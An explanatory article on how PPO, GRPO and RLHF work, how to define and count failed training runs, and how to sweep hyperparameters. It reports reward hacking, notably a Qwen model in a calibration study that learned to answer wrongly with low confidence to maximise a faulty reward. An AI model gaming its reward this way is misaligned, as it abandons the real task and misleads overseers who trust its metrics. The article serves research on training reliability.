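# Hyperparameter sensitivity and policy collapse in deep reinforcement learning and RLHF

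## How PPO, GRPO and RLHF work, and what their main settings do

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. In deep RL, a neural network chooses the actions. Much of the early work used video games and simulated robots. AI companies now also use deep RL to turn language models into assistants and to train them on mathematics and programming.

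Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the size of each update to the network. A full set of them is a configuration, and training once with a configuration is a run. One run of an algorithm can learn while another never does. In policy collapse, a run loses a skill that the network had already acquired. In reward hacking, a run increases a faulty reward while the quality of the work stalls or falls. A few settings often determine which of these happens, but the outcome also depends on the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Most of the evidence concerns two algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and one training recipe, RLHF, so this section explains what each of them computes and where the settings enter.

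### Policy, return, value and advantage

A policy is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. The probability of action a in state s is written π(a | s). The network computes it, and training changes the network's weights, θ. For a simulated robot, the state might be the positions and speeds of its joints, and an action a set of forces on them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) maps text generation onto the same scheme: the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the language model. In the paper's example, a LLaMA model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to choose from at each step.

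The return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode, which may be one game, one attempt at walking or one written answer. Many implementations multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. A value function, V(s), predicts the return still to come from state s if the agent keeps its current policy. The advantage of an action is the return that followed it minus the value function's prediction. Suppose a robot usually collects 100 more points from a certain position, but this time takes a long stride and collects 130. The stride has an advantage of +30. The raw return is a poor measure of how good the stride was, because even a clumsy step from a good position is followed by a high return.

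The value function is usually a neural network as well, and it learns alongside the policy, so its mistakes leak into the advantages. Most PPO implementations limit the damage with generalised advantage estimation. It starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward at step t plus the predicted value of the next state, minus the value predicted a moment earlier. It then adds up the surprises that follow, shrinking each by a further factor γλ. With λ = 0 the estimate depends on the value network for everything beyond one step, which makes it steady but possibly wrong. With λ = 1 it relies on the rewards that actually arrived, which is noisier and less biased.

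### A learner that makes its own data

PPO and its relatives repeat a loop. The program runs the current policy for some episodes and stores every state, action and reward. It uses these to compute an advantage for each action. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. The program then discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy.

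Supervised learning has no such loop because its dataset, such as a million labeled photographs, stays the same whatever the network does. An oversized update makes the next predictions worse, but the next batch is as informative as the last one, so training on it improves the predictions again.

In RL an oversized update also damages the data used for the next update. If an update makes a walking robot lean so far forward that it falls on its second step, every episode in the next batch is a two-step fall. The batch contains no walking for the optimiser to reinforce, so the least bad falls get the highest advantages. Similarly, if an update garbles a language model's writing so that every answer is wrong, every answer earns zero reward and none stands out as the one to imitate. Randomness left in the policy can rescue such a run, because the policy may still find a better action by chance,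 but a nearly deterministic policy has little chance of doing so.

### PPO's clipped objective

Fresh episodes cost time, so it is tempting to take many update steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that with the ordinary policy gradient this often produces "destructively large policy updates". Their remedy, PPO, compares the policy under training with the one that collected the batch. The comparison is the probability ratio

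$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

which equals 1 until the first update. PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

𝔼 is the average over the steps in the batch, and A is the advantage. The product ρA is the unclipped objective for each step, and it increases as the policy makes a good action more likely or a bad one less likely. The clip function returns the ratio ρ if it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer of those two limits. The minimum selects the smaller of ρA and the clipped ratio times A, so the clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one.

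Take an action that had probability 0.20 when the batch was collected, with an advantage of +1 and a clip range ε of 0.2.

| New probability | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped ratio × A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.24 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The objective rises with the probability up to 0.24. Beyond that it is flat, so this action contributes no gradient to raise the probability further. The formula needs the minimum as well as the clip for cases like the top row, where updates for other actions have pushed this action's probability down to 0.10. The minimum selects the unclipped product there, which keeps the full gradient for raising the probability again. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability below 0.16 no longer raises the objective.

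The clip at 0.24 applies only to the current batch. The next batch starts from the new probability, so the policy can still change a lot over many batches. The probability can also pass 0.24 within a single batch, because the clip only removes the incentive to raise it further, and updates for other actions change the same weights.

Schulman and colleagues measured the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three seeds per task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.70 with ε = 0.3. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39. That average was negative because of one task, half cheetah, where training left the policy far worse than a random one, so we can learn little from it about the other six tasks. Three seeds per task are also too few to rank the three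 clip ranges with much confidence, but the gap between clipping and no clipping is much less likely to be due to chance.

The complete objective can have two more terms:

$$L = L^{\text{clip}} - c_1\left(V(s_t) - V_t^{\text{target}}\right)^2 + c_2\, H\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\right].$$

The squared error trains the value function and must appear in the same formula when the policy and value function share one network. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. With discrete actions, entropy is zero when one action has probability 1 and highest when all are equally likely. The entropy bonus therefore raises the objective when the policy keeps alternatives open, and the entropy weight c₂ sets by how much. The bonus is optional in PPO, and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their robot experiments.

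An epoch is one pass over the collected batch. PPO usually makes several, splitting the batch into minibatches and making one update for each. In *Lecture 4* of a course on RLHF, Lambert points out that the ratio moves away from 1 as soon as the first minibatch has changed the weights, so the clip can start to act within the first epoch. If the learner makes only one update per batch, the ratio is always exactly 1, so the clip never acts and ε has no effect. Lambert gives 2 to 6 epochs as typical for language models and considers the data too out of date after about six.

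### Training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's choices, because the helpfulness of an answer, unlike the score in a game, has no obvious formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which has three stages.

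Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The result is the supervised model.

The next stage produces a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers broke every ranking into pairs. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, training minimises

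$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right),$$

where x is the prompt and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model scores the preferred answer further above the other. Only differences enter it, so the zero point of the score is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the contractors' own answers averaged 0. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, of 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

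RL comes last. The supervised model becomes the starting policy, it answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and PPO updates the policy. Ouyang and colleagues did not maximise the score alone, however. With the term for extra training on ordinary text left out, their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

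Both averages are over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, and the fraction divides the policy's probability of writing y by the reference policy's. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the supervised model. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, between the two policies, so the objective is reward minus β times KL distance. If the policy is 150 times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer, the logarithm is about 5, and with β = 0.1 the answer must earn about 0.5 more reward to offset the penalty. The penalty exists because the reward model is a proxy. Most of its training comparisons came from supervised models, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from that kind of text. The exact optimum of the objective is the reference policy reweighted towards answers with high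 reward, and β sets the strength of the reweighting.

PPO inside RLHF thus has two restraints, which are easy to confuse. The clip compares the current policy with the one that generated the latest batch, so its point of comparison resets with every batch. The KL penalty compares the current policy with the reference, so it grows as small steps add up.

### GRPO and automatically checked answers

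RLHF with PPO keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value function. The value function is the awkward one. It is often as large as the policy, and it has to predict a final score from half an answer, though usually only the last token receives one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to do without it. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

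$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in answer i receives this one advantage, which then goes into the same clipped objective as in PPO.

Suppose the policy writes 16 answers, with reward 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise. If four are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets about +3.9, so the update reinforces rare successes more strongly. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every answer equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the question. The standard deviation is then zero, so the code also needs a guard against dividing by it. The quality of the comparison depends on the group, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook,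 notes that GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt than PPO does.

*DeepSeekMath* still scored answers with a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same company's report on its reasoning models, used automatic checks instead for mathematics, code and logic. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or runs submitted code against test cases. A further reward covers the required format. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models on these tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale RL. With this method, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The automatic checks are still a proxy, because they test only the answer and the format, not the reasoning.

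GRPO also moves the KL penalty. PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward at every token, before computing advantages. GRPO subtracts it directly in the objective, using the estimate

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is never negative. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that PPO's placement adds up the penalty over the whole answer and so may discourage long ones, which matters when the aim is long reasoning. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Under that rule β limits how far the policy moves within each stretch of 400 steps, and places no limit on the total distance.

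GRPO drops PPO's value function, which saves memory and removes settings such as λ. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a set of mathematics problems, PPO with λ at 0.95, the usual default, did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ at 1.0 nearly matched it. Anyone who had tried only the default would have blamed PPO itself for a gap that came mostly from λ. This is a single comparison on one 16-billion-parameter model, by the company that invented GRPO, but Lambert also lists 0.95 as typical for RLHF.

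### Where the settings enter

Staleness, or how far the policy generating answers lags behind the one being trained, is the only main setting that depends more on the computing system than on the formula. Long answers vary widely in how long they take to generate, and waiting for the slowest leaves chips idle. Many systems therefore generate answers on some machines while training on others, and copy the new weights across only occasionally. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines S as the number of learner updates between copies. Within each cycle, the generating policy goes from 0 to S − 1 updates behind, then catches up at the next copy. S = 1 is the ideal on-policy case, in which every update uses data from the current policy.

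*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) distinguishes policy lag, the age of the data measured in updates, from policy drift, the actual gap between the two policies' token probabilities. The same lag can produce more drift when each update is larger. The paper's method also stores the probability with which each token was sampled. Recomputing this probability later can make the probability ratio wrong from the start, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model may compute slightly different probabilities even with the same weights.

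Staleness can occur even without separate machines. *DeepSeek-R1* describes splitting each round of 8,192 answers into 16 minibatches, with one update per minibatch, which gives S = 16 under Song and colleagues' definition. *DeepSeekMath* used a single update per round, so S was 1 and clipping had no effect.

Published values of β, the KL penalty coefficient, vary widely. With GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, while Lambert's illustrative range for PPO is 0.01 to 0.1. The GRPO and PPO values are not directly comparable, because the two methods treat the scale of the reward differently. In the RLHF objective, doubling every reward changes the balance between reward and KL penalty exactly as halving β would. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the reward's overall scale, so its KL penalty is weighed against advantages of a standard size.

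The clip range varies even more. Lambert gives 0.1 to 0.2, while the first RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 10. With ε = 10, the band runs from −9 to 11. A ratio can't be negative, so the lower edge has no effect. The action in the worked example could never reach the upper edge, since raising its probability from 0.20 to 1 gives a ratio of only 5. DeepSeek nonetheless reports that the clip range is crucial, because too low a value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while too high a value may make training unstable.

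Batch size matters more in RL than a reader used to supervised learning might expect, because RL gradients are estimated from sampled episodes. Lambert says they are orders of magnitude noisier than gradients from labelled data. For OpenAI's Dota 2 system, increasing the batch size stopped helping much only once batches reached millions of game steps.

| Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far one update moves the network's weights |
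| Clip range (ε) | How far the probability ratio can move from 1 before the objective stops rewarding further change |
| Epochs per batch | How many times the learner goes over the same data before collecting more |
| Batch size | How much experience each update averages over, and so how noisy the update is |
| Entropy weight | How strongly the objective favours a policy that keeps several actions likely |
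| KL coefficient (β) | The price, in reward, of moving away from the reference policy |
| Reward scale | The size of the rewards that reach the learner, and so their weight against the other terms |
| Staleness (S) | The number of learner updates between refreshes of the policy that generates the data |

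## Deciding what counts as a failed run and how often runs fail

To show that a setting makes training fail, an experimenter first has to decide which runs failed. The reward curve alone is not enough, because runs can fail in at least five ways, and in two of them the curve can still look good.

| Outcome | Signs in the logs | Does the training reward show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never learning | The return stays near the level of an untrained policy | Yes, if the run is long enough |
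| Numerical divergence | Losses, weights or value predictions grow without bound or become undefined | Often, but sometimes late |
| Policy collapse | The return rises, then falls a long way and stays low | Yes, unless an average over many tasks hides it |
| Entropy collapse | The policy's entropy drops almost to zero | No |
| Reward hacking | The reward rises while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls | No |

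Entropy collapse is easy to miss because a policy that always repeats one good action can keep earning a high reward. The harm appears later, if conditions change or if a better action exists that the policy no longer tries. In GRPO, entropy collapse can also stop learning, because when all the sampled answers to a prompt are identical, each gets an advantage of zero.

Reward hacking can make a failed run look successful. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions and state a confidence c between 0 and 1. One of their reward schemes gave −(1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, so the best possible reward was 0. Under this scheme, a model that is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 averages −0.09, while a model that always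 answers wrongly with a confidence near 0 gets almost exactly 0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model ended up answering wrongly with low confidence. It got 0.03% of the easy questions in a mathematics dataset right, against 95% after training on correctness alone.

A run that appears not to be learning may only be slow. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) studied soft actor-critic (SAC), an RL algorithm that reuses stored experience, with 16 network updates for every step of experience. On the half-cheetah task, seven runs had a median return of 24.5 between 20,000 and 30,000 steps but 425.5 by step 60,000, so anyone who stopped at 30,000 steps would have recorded failures.

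### A written rule for policy collapse

Policy collapse is a matter of degree, so counting collapsed runs requires a cut-off. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, set one for SlipperyAnt, a simulated ant-like robot that must keep running while the ground friction changes. They trained it with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. A run counted as collapsed if its return dropped at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. A smaller drop might only reflect a change of friction, and a shorter one might be noise.

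Such long training can cause loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn new targets. Some neurons become dormant, which means that they barely respond to any input. Three earlier methods, CBP, ReDo and ReGraMa, completely reset neurons that contribute little. McCutcheon and colleagues argue that these abrupt resets can themselves destabilise training. Their own method, Calibrated Partial Resets (CPR), moves each of a neuron's incoming weights w a small way towards a fresh random starting value w₀:

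$$w \leftarrow (1-k)\,w + k\,w_0.$$

The size of k depends on the neuron's utility, which CPR estimates from the size of its gradients. In SlipperyAnt, a neuron with below-average utility gets k = 0.015 once every 1,000 updates. A neuron with utility 20% above average gets about 8% of that.

The researchers compared CPR with the three full-reset methods, with Shrink & Perturb, which shrinks all weights equally and adds noise, and with the ordinary optimiser Adam. They ran 15 seeds of each. The averages below leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the seeds, and the last column gives the range of the middle half. The lowest returns in this task are near −2,000.

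| Method | Average peak return | Average final return | Final return, middle half of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR | 8,380 | 7,494 | 7,259 to 7,724 |
| CBP | 7,495 | 5,643 | 2,920 to 6,614 |
| ReGraMa | 6,804 | 4,635 | −1,823 to 6,022 |
| ReDo | 6,459 | 3,883 | −1,848 to 5,504 |
| Shrink & Perturb | 7,812 | −341 | −1,997 to 7,479 |
| Adam | 8,034 | −1,921 | −1,998 to −1,829 |

The average score for Shrink & Perturb, −341, is badly misleading. Some of its runs finished near the best scores in the table and others at the very bottom, so hardly any were close to −341. This kind of average also drops the lowest quarter of the seeds, so three collapsed runs out of 15 would barely affect it.

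At a threshold of 8,000, CPR had no collapses in 15 seeds and every other method had at least one. At 4,000, CPR still had none, while Adam and the three full-reset methods each collapsed in more than 40% of runs, or at least 7 of 15. If CPR and Adam had the same failure rate, seven failures would all fall on Adam about 0.3% of the time. But at 10,000, ReDo and ReGraMa had no collapses either.

That last result is weak evidence for ReDo and ReGraMa. A run that peaks at 6,459, the average for ReDo, and then falls to the floor of −2,000 has lost about 8,500, so it can never count as a collapse under a threshold of 10,000. McCutcheon and colleagues point out this flaw in the higher threshold, but their preferred threshold of 8,000 has it too, to a lesser degree. A quarter of the ReDo seeds never got above about 2,000, so under the 8,000 rule they would be counted as survivors even if they fell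 to the floor. A fixed drop therefore favours methods that learn little. Counting runs that never learned separately, or defining collapse as the loss of a fraction of the run's own peak, would reduce the problem.

The failure rates also reflect the configuration as much as the method. McCutcheon and colleagues deliberately collected small batches and found that larger ones delayed Adam's collapses. They published search ranges for the reset methods' settings but none for Adam, which ran at a fairly high learning rate of 0.001. Adam might have collapsed less often with better tuning.

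As in SlipperyAnt, CPR did best on a humanoid robot with changing friction. Its average final return was 4,611, compared with 4,001 for ReGraMa, the next best method, and 1,737 for Adam. On ten robot-arm tasks that stayed the same throughout 2 million steps, all the methods performed similarly. Such short runs on fixed tasks would not have revealed the collapses seen in SlipperyAnt.

### The same runs, counted four ways

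In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) preregistered four rules for deciding whether a task had collapsed and applied all of them to the same runs. They used PPO to fine-tune a robot-control model on seven simulated tasks at once. Under every rule, a task had collapsed if its success rate fell below half of its level before RL. The rules required this drop in the last five evaluations pooled, in the last evaluation, in two consecutive evaluations, or in any single evaluation. The table shows how many of the seven tasks collapsed in the three runs with a fixed amount of exploration noise.

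| Run | Overall success | Last five pooled | Last one | Two in a row | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 32% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Second seed | 47% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Third seed | 51% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the second run, overall success fell from 65% before RL to 47%, a seemingly moderate decline, even though four of the seven tasks had collapsed by the last evaluation. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu care about individual tasks because a policy that still succeeds occasionally can learn from those successes, whereas one that always fails may never receive the reward again. Some of the disagreement between the rules is measurement noise. When Yardımcı and Çoğurcu evaluated one saved policy four times, its overall success ranged from 55% to 63%, and each evaluation includes only 30 episodes per task.

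Rules for deciding whether a language model's training run has failed also vary. Song and colleagues look for an abrupt, severe drop in reward and call a run stable if none occurs before training ends, though it might have collapsed with more training. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use rewards that favour short answers, and they require both a lasting loss of accuracy and very short reasoning.

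A good record also makes clear which runs the failure rate covers. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026), a study of supervised pretraining at low numerical precision, divides the number of collapses by the number of runs launched. It also lists the last logged step of every surviving run, so readers know how long each one had a chance to fail. The paper counts one run as neither collapsed nor healthy because it fit neither pattern.

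### How much depends on the seed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep RL papers Henderson and colleagues had reviewed, and their own, used five seeds or fewer.

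More seeds make averages repeatable. *GEP-PG* (2018) ran DDPG, another algorithm for simulated robots, 40 times and drew random groups of 20 from these runs. Two such groups appeared to differ between 0% and 5% of the time, depending on the test. But averages can be repeatable even when runs often fail. If one run in five collapses, two groups of 20 will each contain about four collapsed runs, and their averages will be similar. Seeing the failures requires plotting or counting the individual runs. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024), a study of collapse in PPO, shades the range from the worst to the best of its five seeds for this reason.

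Researchers who choose which seeds to report after seeing the results can leave out every failed run. If 25 of 30 runs failed, the best 5 would show no failures. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to reproduce published results for SAC and came much closer to them after keeping only the best 5 of 30 seeds. The paper calls this bad practice and did it only to investigate the mismatch. The closer match doesn't prove that the original researchers selected their seeds.

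### When the same seed gives a different result

Runs with the same seeds can have different outcomes. Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In one run, accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero within 60 steps, while the loss and the gradient spiked. They started again with the same model and data seeds, and the second run did not collapse. They used the second run for their results and described the first in an appendix.

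One likely reason is that a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) fixed all its random seeds for GRPO but did not force the GPU to use deterministic operations, and warns that a new run may therefore end with different weights. In RL, a rounding difference can change one sampled token, which can change the rest of the answer and the data for the next update.

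Whether a run fails can also depend on the hardware. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained a network to predict what happens next in a lunar landing game and used its predictions to plan each move. With one seed, landing performance collapsed on an Nvidia RTX 3080 but not on an RTX 5090. Across eight seeds with identical code, five runs collapsed. None collapsed with the same eight seeds on Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task.

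Not every collapse is a matter of luck. Tan and colleagues also trained two Llama models, one under four reward schemes and the other under eight, with a lowered learning rate for one model and a very tight cap on the gradient for the other. All 12 runs improved at first and then collapsed. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why only some outcomes change on a rerun. It studied self-consistency training, which rewards a language model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and located boundaries between settings that lead to collapse and settings that prevent it. In 72 repeat runs with new seeds, no result beyond either boundary changed. Between the boundaries, a new seed could shift the point of collapse by one step on the grid of settings. A configuration whose outcome reverses on a rerun may therefore be close to such a boundary, though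 a single pair of runs like Gemma's can't establish that.

### Does RL fail more often than supervised learning?

Many practitioners would say that reinforcement learning runs fail far more often than supervised learning runs. The feedback loop between policy and data is a good reason to expect this. A direct test would train the same network with both methods on many seeds, apply comparable failure criteria, and count the failures. The available evidence is much less complete.

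In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) deliberately disturbed training. On half cheetah, a single spike in the learning rate made PPO collapse permanently, while SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, stayed stable. This experiment compares RL algorithms only with one another. For failures in ordinary large-scale pretraining, they relied on developers' reports of loss spikes in GPT-3 and LLaMA, and of trouble in PaLM that forced a return to an earlier checkpoint. These reports show that supervised training can fail, but not how often.

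Supervised training sometimes fails. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model on web text with a standard recipe and eight seeds, and three of the eight runs failed to converge. Their perplexities, a measure of prediction error, were 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, while the other five were between 19.0 and 19.7. Other recipes vary much less across seeds. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), changing the seed of a 124-million-parameter model shifted its training loss by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

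Smolyanskiy and Shock's lunar landing network learned by supervised prediction from 872 recorded games played by people. Its error on held-out games kept falling while the landings got worse, and the failure appeared only when a planner used the network to choose actions. Part of RL's reputation may come from this difference in testing, because RL researchers measure how well a system acts, which can reveal weaknesses that a supervised loss misses.

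It is reasonable to expect RL to fail far more often, but these counts are too small to confirm it. At 95% confidence, three failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 9% to 76%, and five in eight with a rate from 24% to 91%.

### What a handful of seeds can show

Suppose that a configuration fails with probability p and that runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has shrunk to 5%:

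$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Runs, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 15 | 18% | 4% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.1% |

Published work often uses five runs. Even if none of them fail, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. CPR had no failures in 15 runs, which is consistent with a rate of up to 18%. This is good evidence that it collapses less often than Adam, but weak evidence that it never collapses. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure. That is feasible for SlipperyAnt, where a run takes about an hour on one graphics card, but not for most large language models.

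Failure rates are hard to estimate from a few runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model with three seeds. Two runs scored about 76 and one scored 68.7, which the paper describes as an occasional failure affecting roughly one run in three. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 1% to 91%.

With only a few seeds per configuration, it takes a large difference in the number of failed runs to show that one configuration fails more often than another. If two configurations have the same failure rate and three of their ten runs fail, five seeds each, there is about an 8% chance that all three failures come from a particular one of them. If four runs fail, the chance is about 2%.

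Searching over many configurations makes it even easier to find one with no failures by chance. McCutcheon and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings for CPR on five seeds each. If every combination had failed in 20% of runs, about 18 of the 54 would still have had no failures in their five runs. The researchers picked the combination with the highest average final return and then tested it on 15 new seeds. The bound of 18% is valid only because those seeds played no part in the choice.

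## Sweeping the settings and ranking their importance

A sweep trains an algorithm with many configurations and compares the results. A sweep meant to find the best configuration should spend most of its runs where results are already good. Finding out which settings matter most requires runs spread over the whole range, including the parts where training goes badly.

### Choosing settings, ranges and scales

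In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023), Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu point out that many RL papers tune only two or three settings. They varied the settings of PPO, SAC and DQN one at a time, with five seeds per value. The worst value of a setting performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

That count is weaker evidence than it seems. Some sweeps had ten values. Even if a setting had no effect, the worst of ten five-seed averages would typically fall about 1.4 standard deviations below the best. But Eimer and colleagues also found that median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13 cases, which is harder to attribute to noise. They recommend tuning every setting that is likely to matter, and they tuned up to 14 at once.

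A sweep needs a range and a sampling scale for each setting. For PPO's learning rate, Eimer and colleagues searched from 0.000001 to 0.1. With uniform sampling over that range, about 90% of the draws fall above 0.01, where PPO rarely works, and only one in a thousand falls below 0.0001. On a log scale, each factor of ten gets the same share, so 40% of the draws fall below 0.0001. A log scale suits any setting whose effect depends on proportional changes, such as the learning rate or the KL coefficient. For the discount factor γ, the log scale should apply to 1 − γ, because γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps and γ = 0.999 gives roughly 1,000. A linear scale is fine for the clip range or the number of epochs.

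If the best value is at the edge of a range, the range was probably too narrow. Extending it takes a few more runs, which are needed to find the optimum.

### Grid, random or space-filling sampling

A grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. Its results are easy to read because every value of one setting appears with the same values of all the others. It suits on/off switches or sweeps of two or three settings, but the number of runs grows quickly as settings are added. Three values for each of seven settings take 2,187 runs, and if only the learning rate matters, those runs test just three learning rates.

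Random search draws a new value for every setting in every run, so 50 runs test 50 learning rates. Researchers can stop or extend the search at any point. Random draws leave gaps and clusters by chance, which matters most when there are few draws. A space-filling design reduces this unevenness. For example, *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues, 2023) chose 128 configurations with a Sobol sequence, a list of points constructed to cover a space evenly.

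Sampling every setting at once can fail when there are many. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) studied more than 50 choices in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* and found that agents trained with fully random configurations learned little or nothing. Suppose each setting has a 10% chance of drawing a ruinous value. With 10 settings, 65% of configurations contain at least one, and with 50 settings more than 99% do. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore started from a configuration known to work and sampled one group of related choices at a time. They included the learning rate in every group because it interacts with many other choices.

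Varying one setting at a time takes even less compute, but it misses these interactions. If a larger minibatch works only with a higher learning rate, a sweep of minibatch sizes at a fixed learning rate will make large minibatches look bad.

Some tuning programs save computation by stopping weak configurations early. DEHB, one of the tools that Eimer and colleagues tested, runs many configurations briefly and trains only the promising ones for longer. This works if early results predict final ones. Stopping runs early is a poor way to study policy collapse, though, because a configuration that collapses late looks good in a short run, and if the program drops a configuration early, researchers can't see whether it would have collapsed later.

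### Separate seeds for tuning and testing

The best configuration in a sweep usually scores well partly because of lucky seeds, so it needs to be tested on new ones. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the task is to swing the tip of a two-part pendulum above a line, and then tested the chosen configurations on ten new seeds. The table gives the average number of steps this took. Lower is better, and an episode stops after 500 steps.

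| Tuning seeds | Random search, tuning | Random search, new seeds | DEHB, tuning | DEHB, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 137 | 71 | 341 |
| 3 | 88 | 99 | 76 | 381 |
| 5 | 89 | 117 | 79 | 465 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 156 | 465 |

When random search uses only one tuning seed, the best-scoring configuration looks far better than it is. Using three or more seeds mostly closes this gap.

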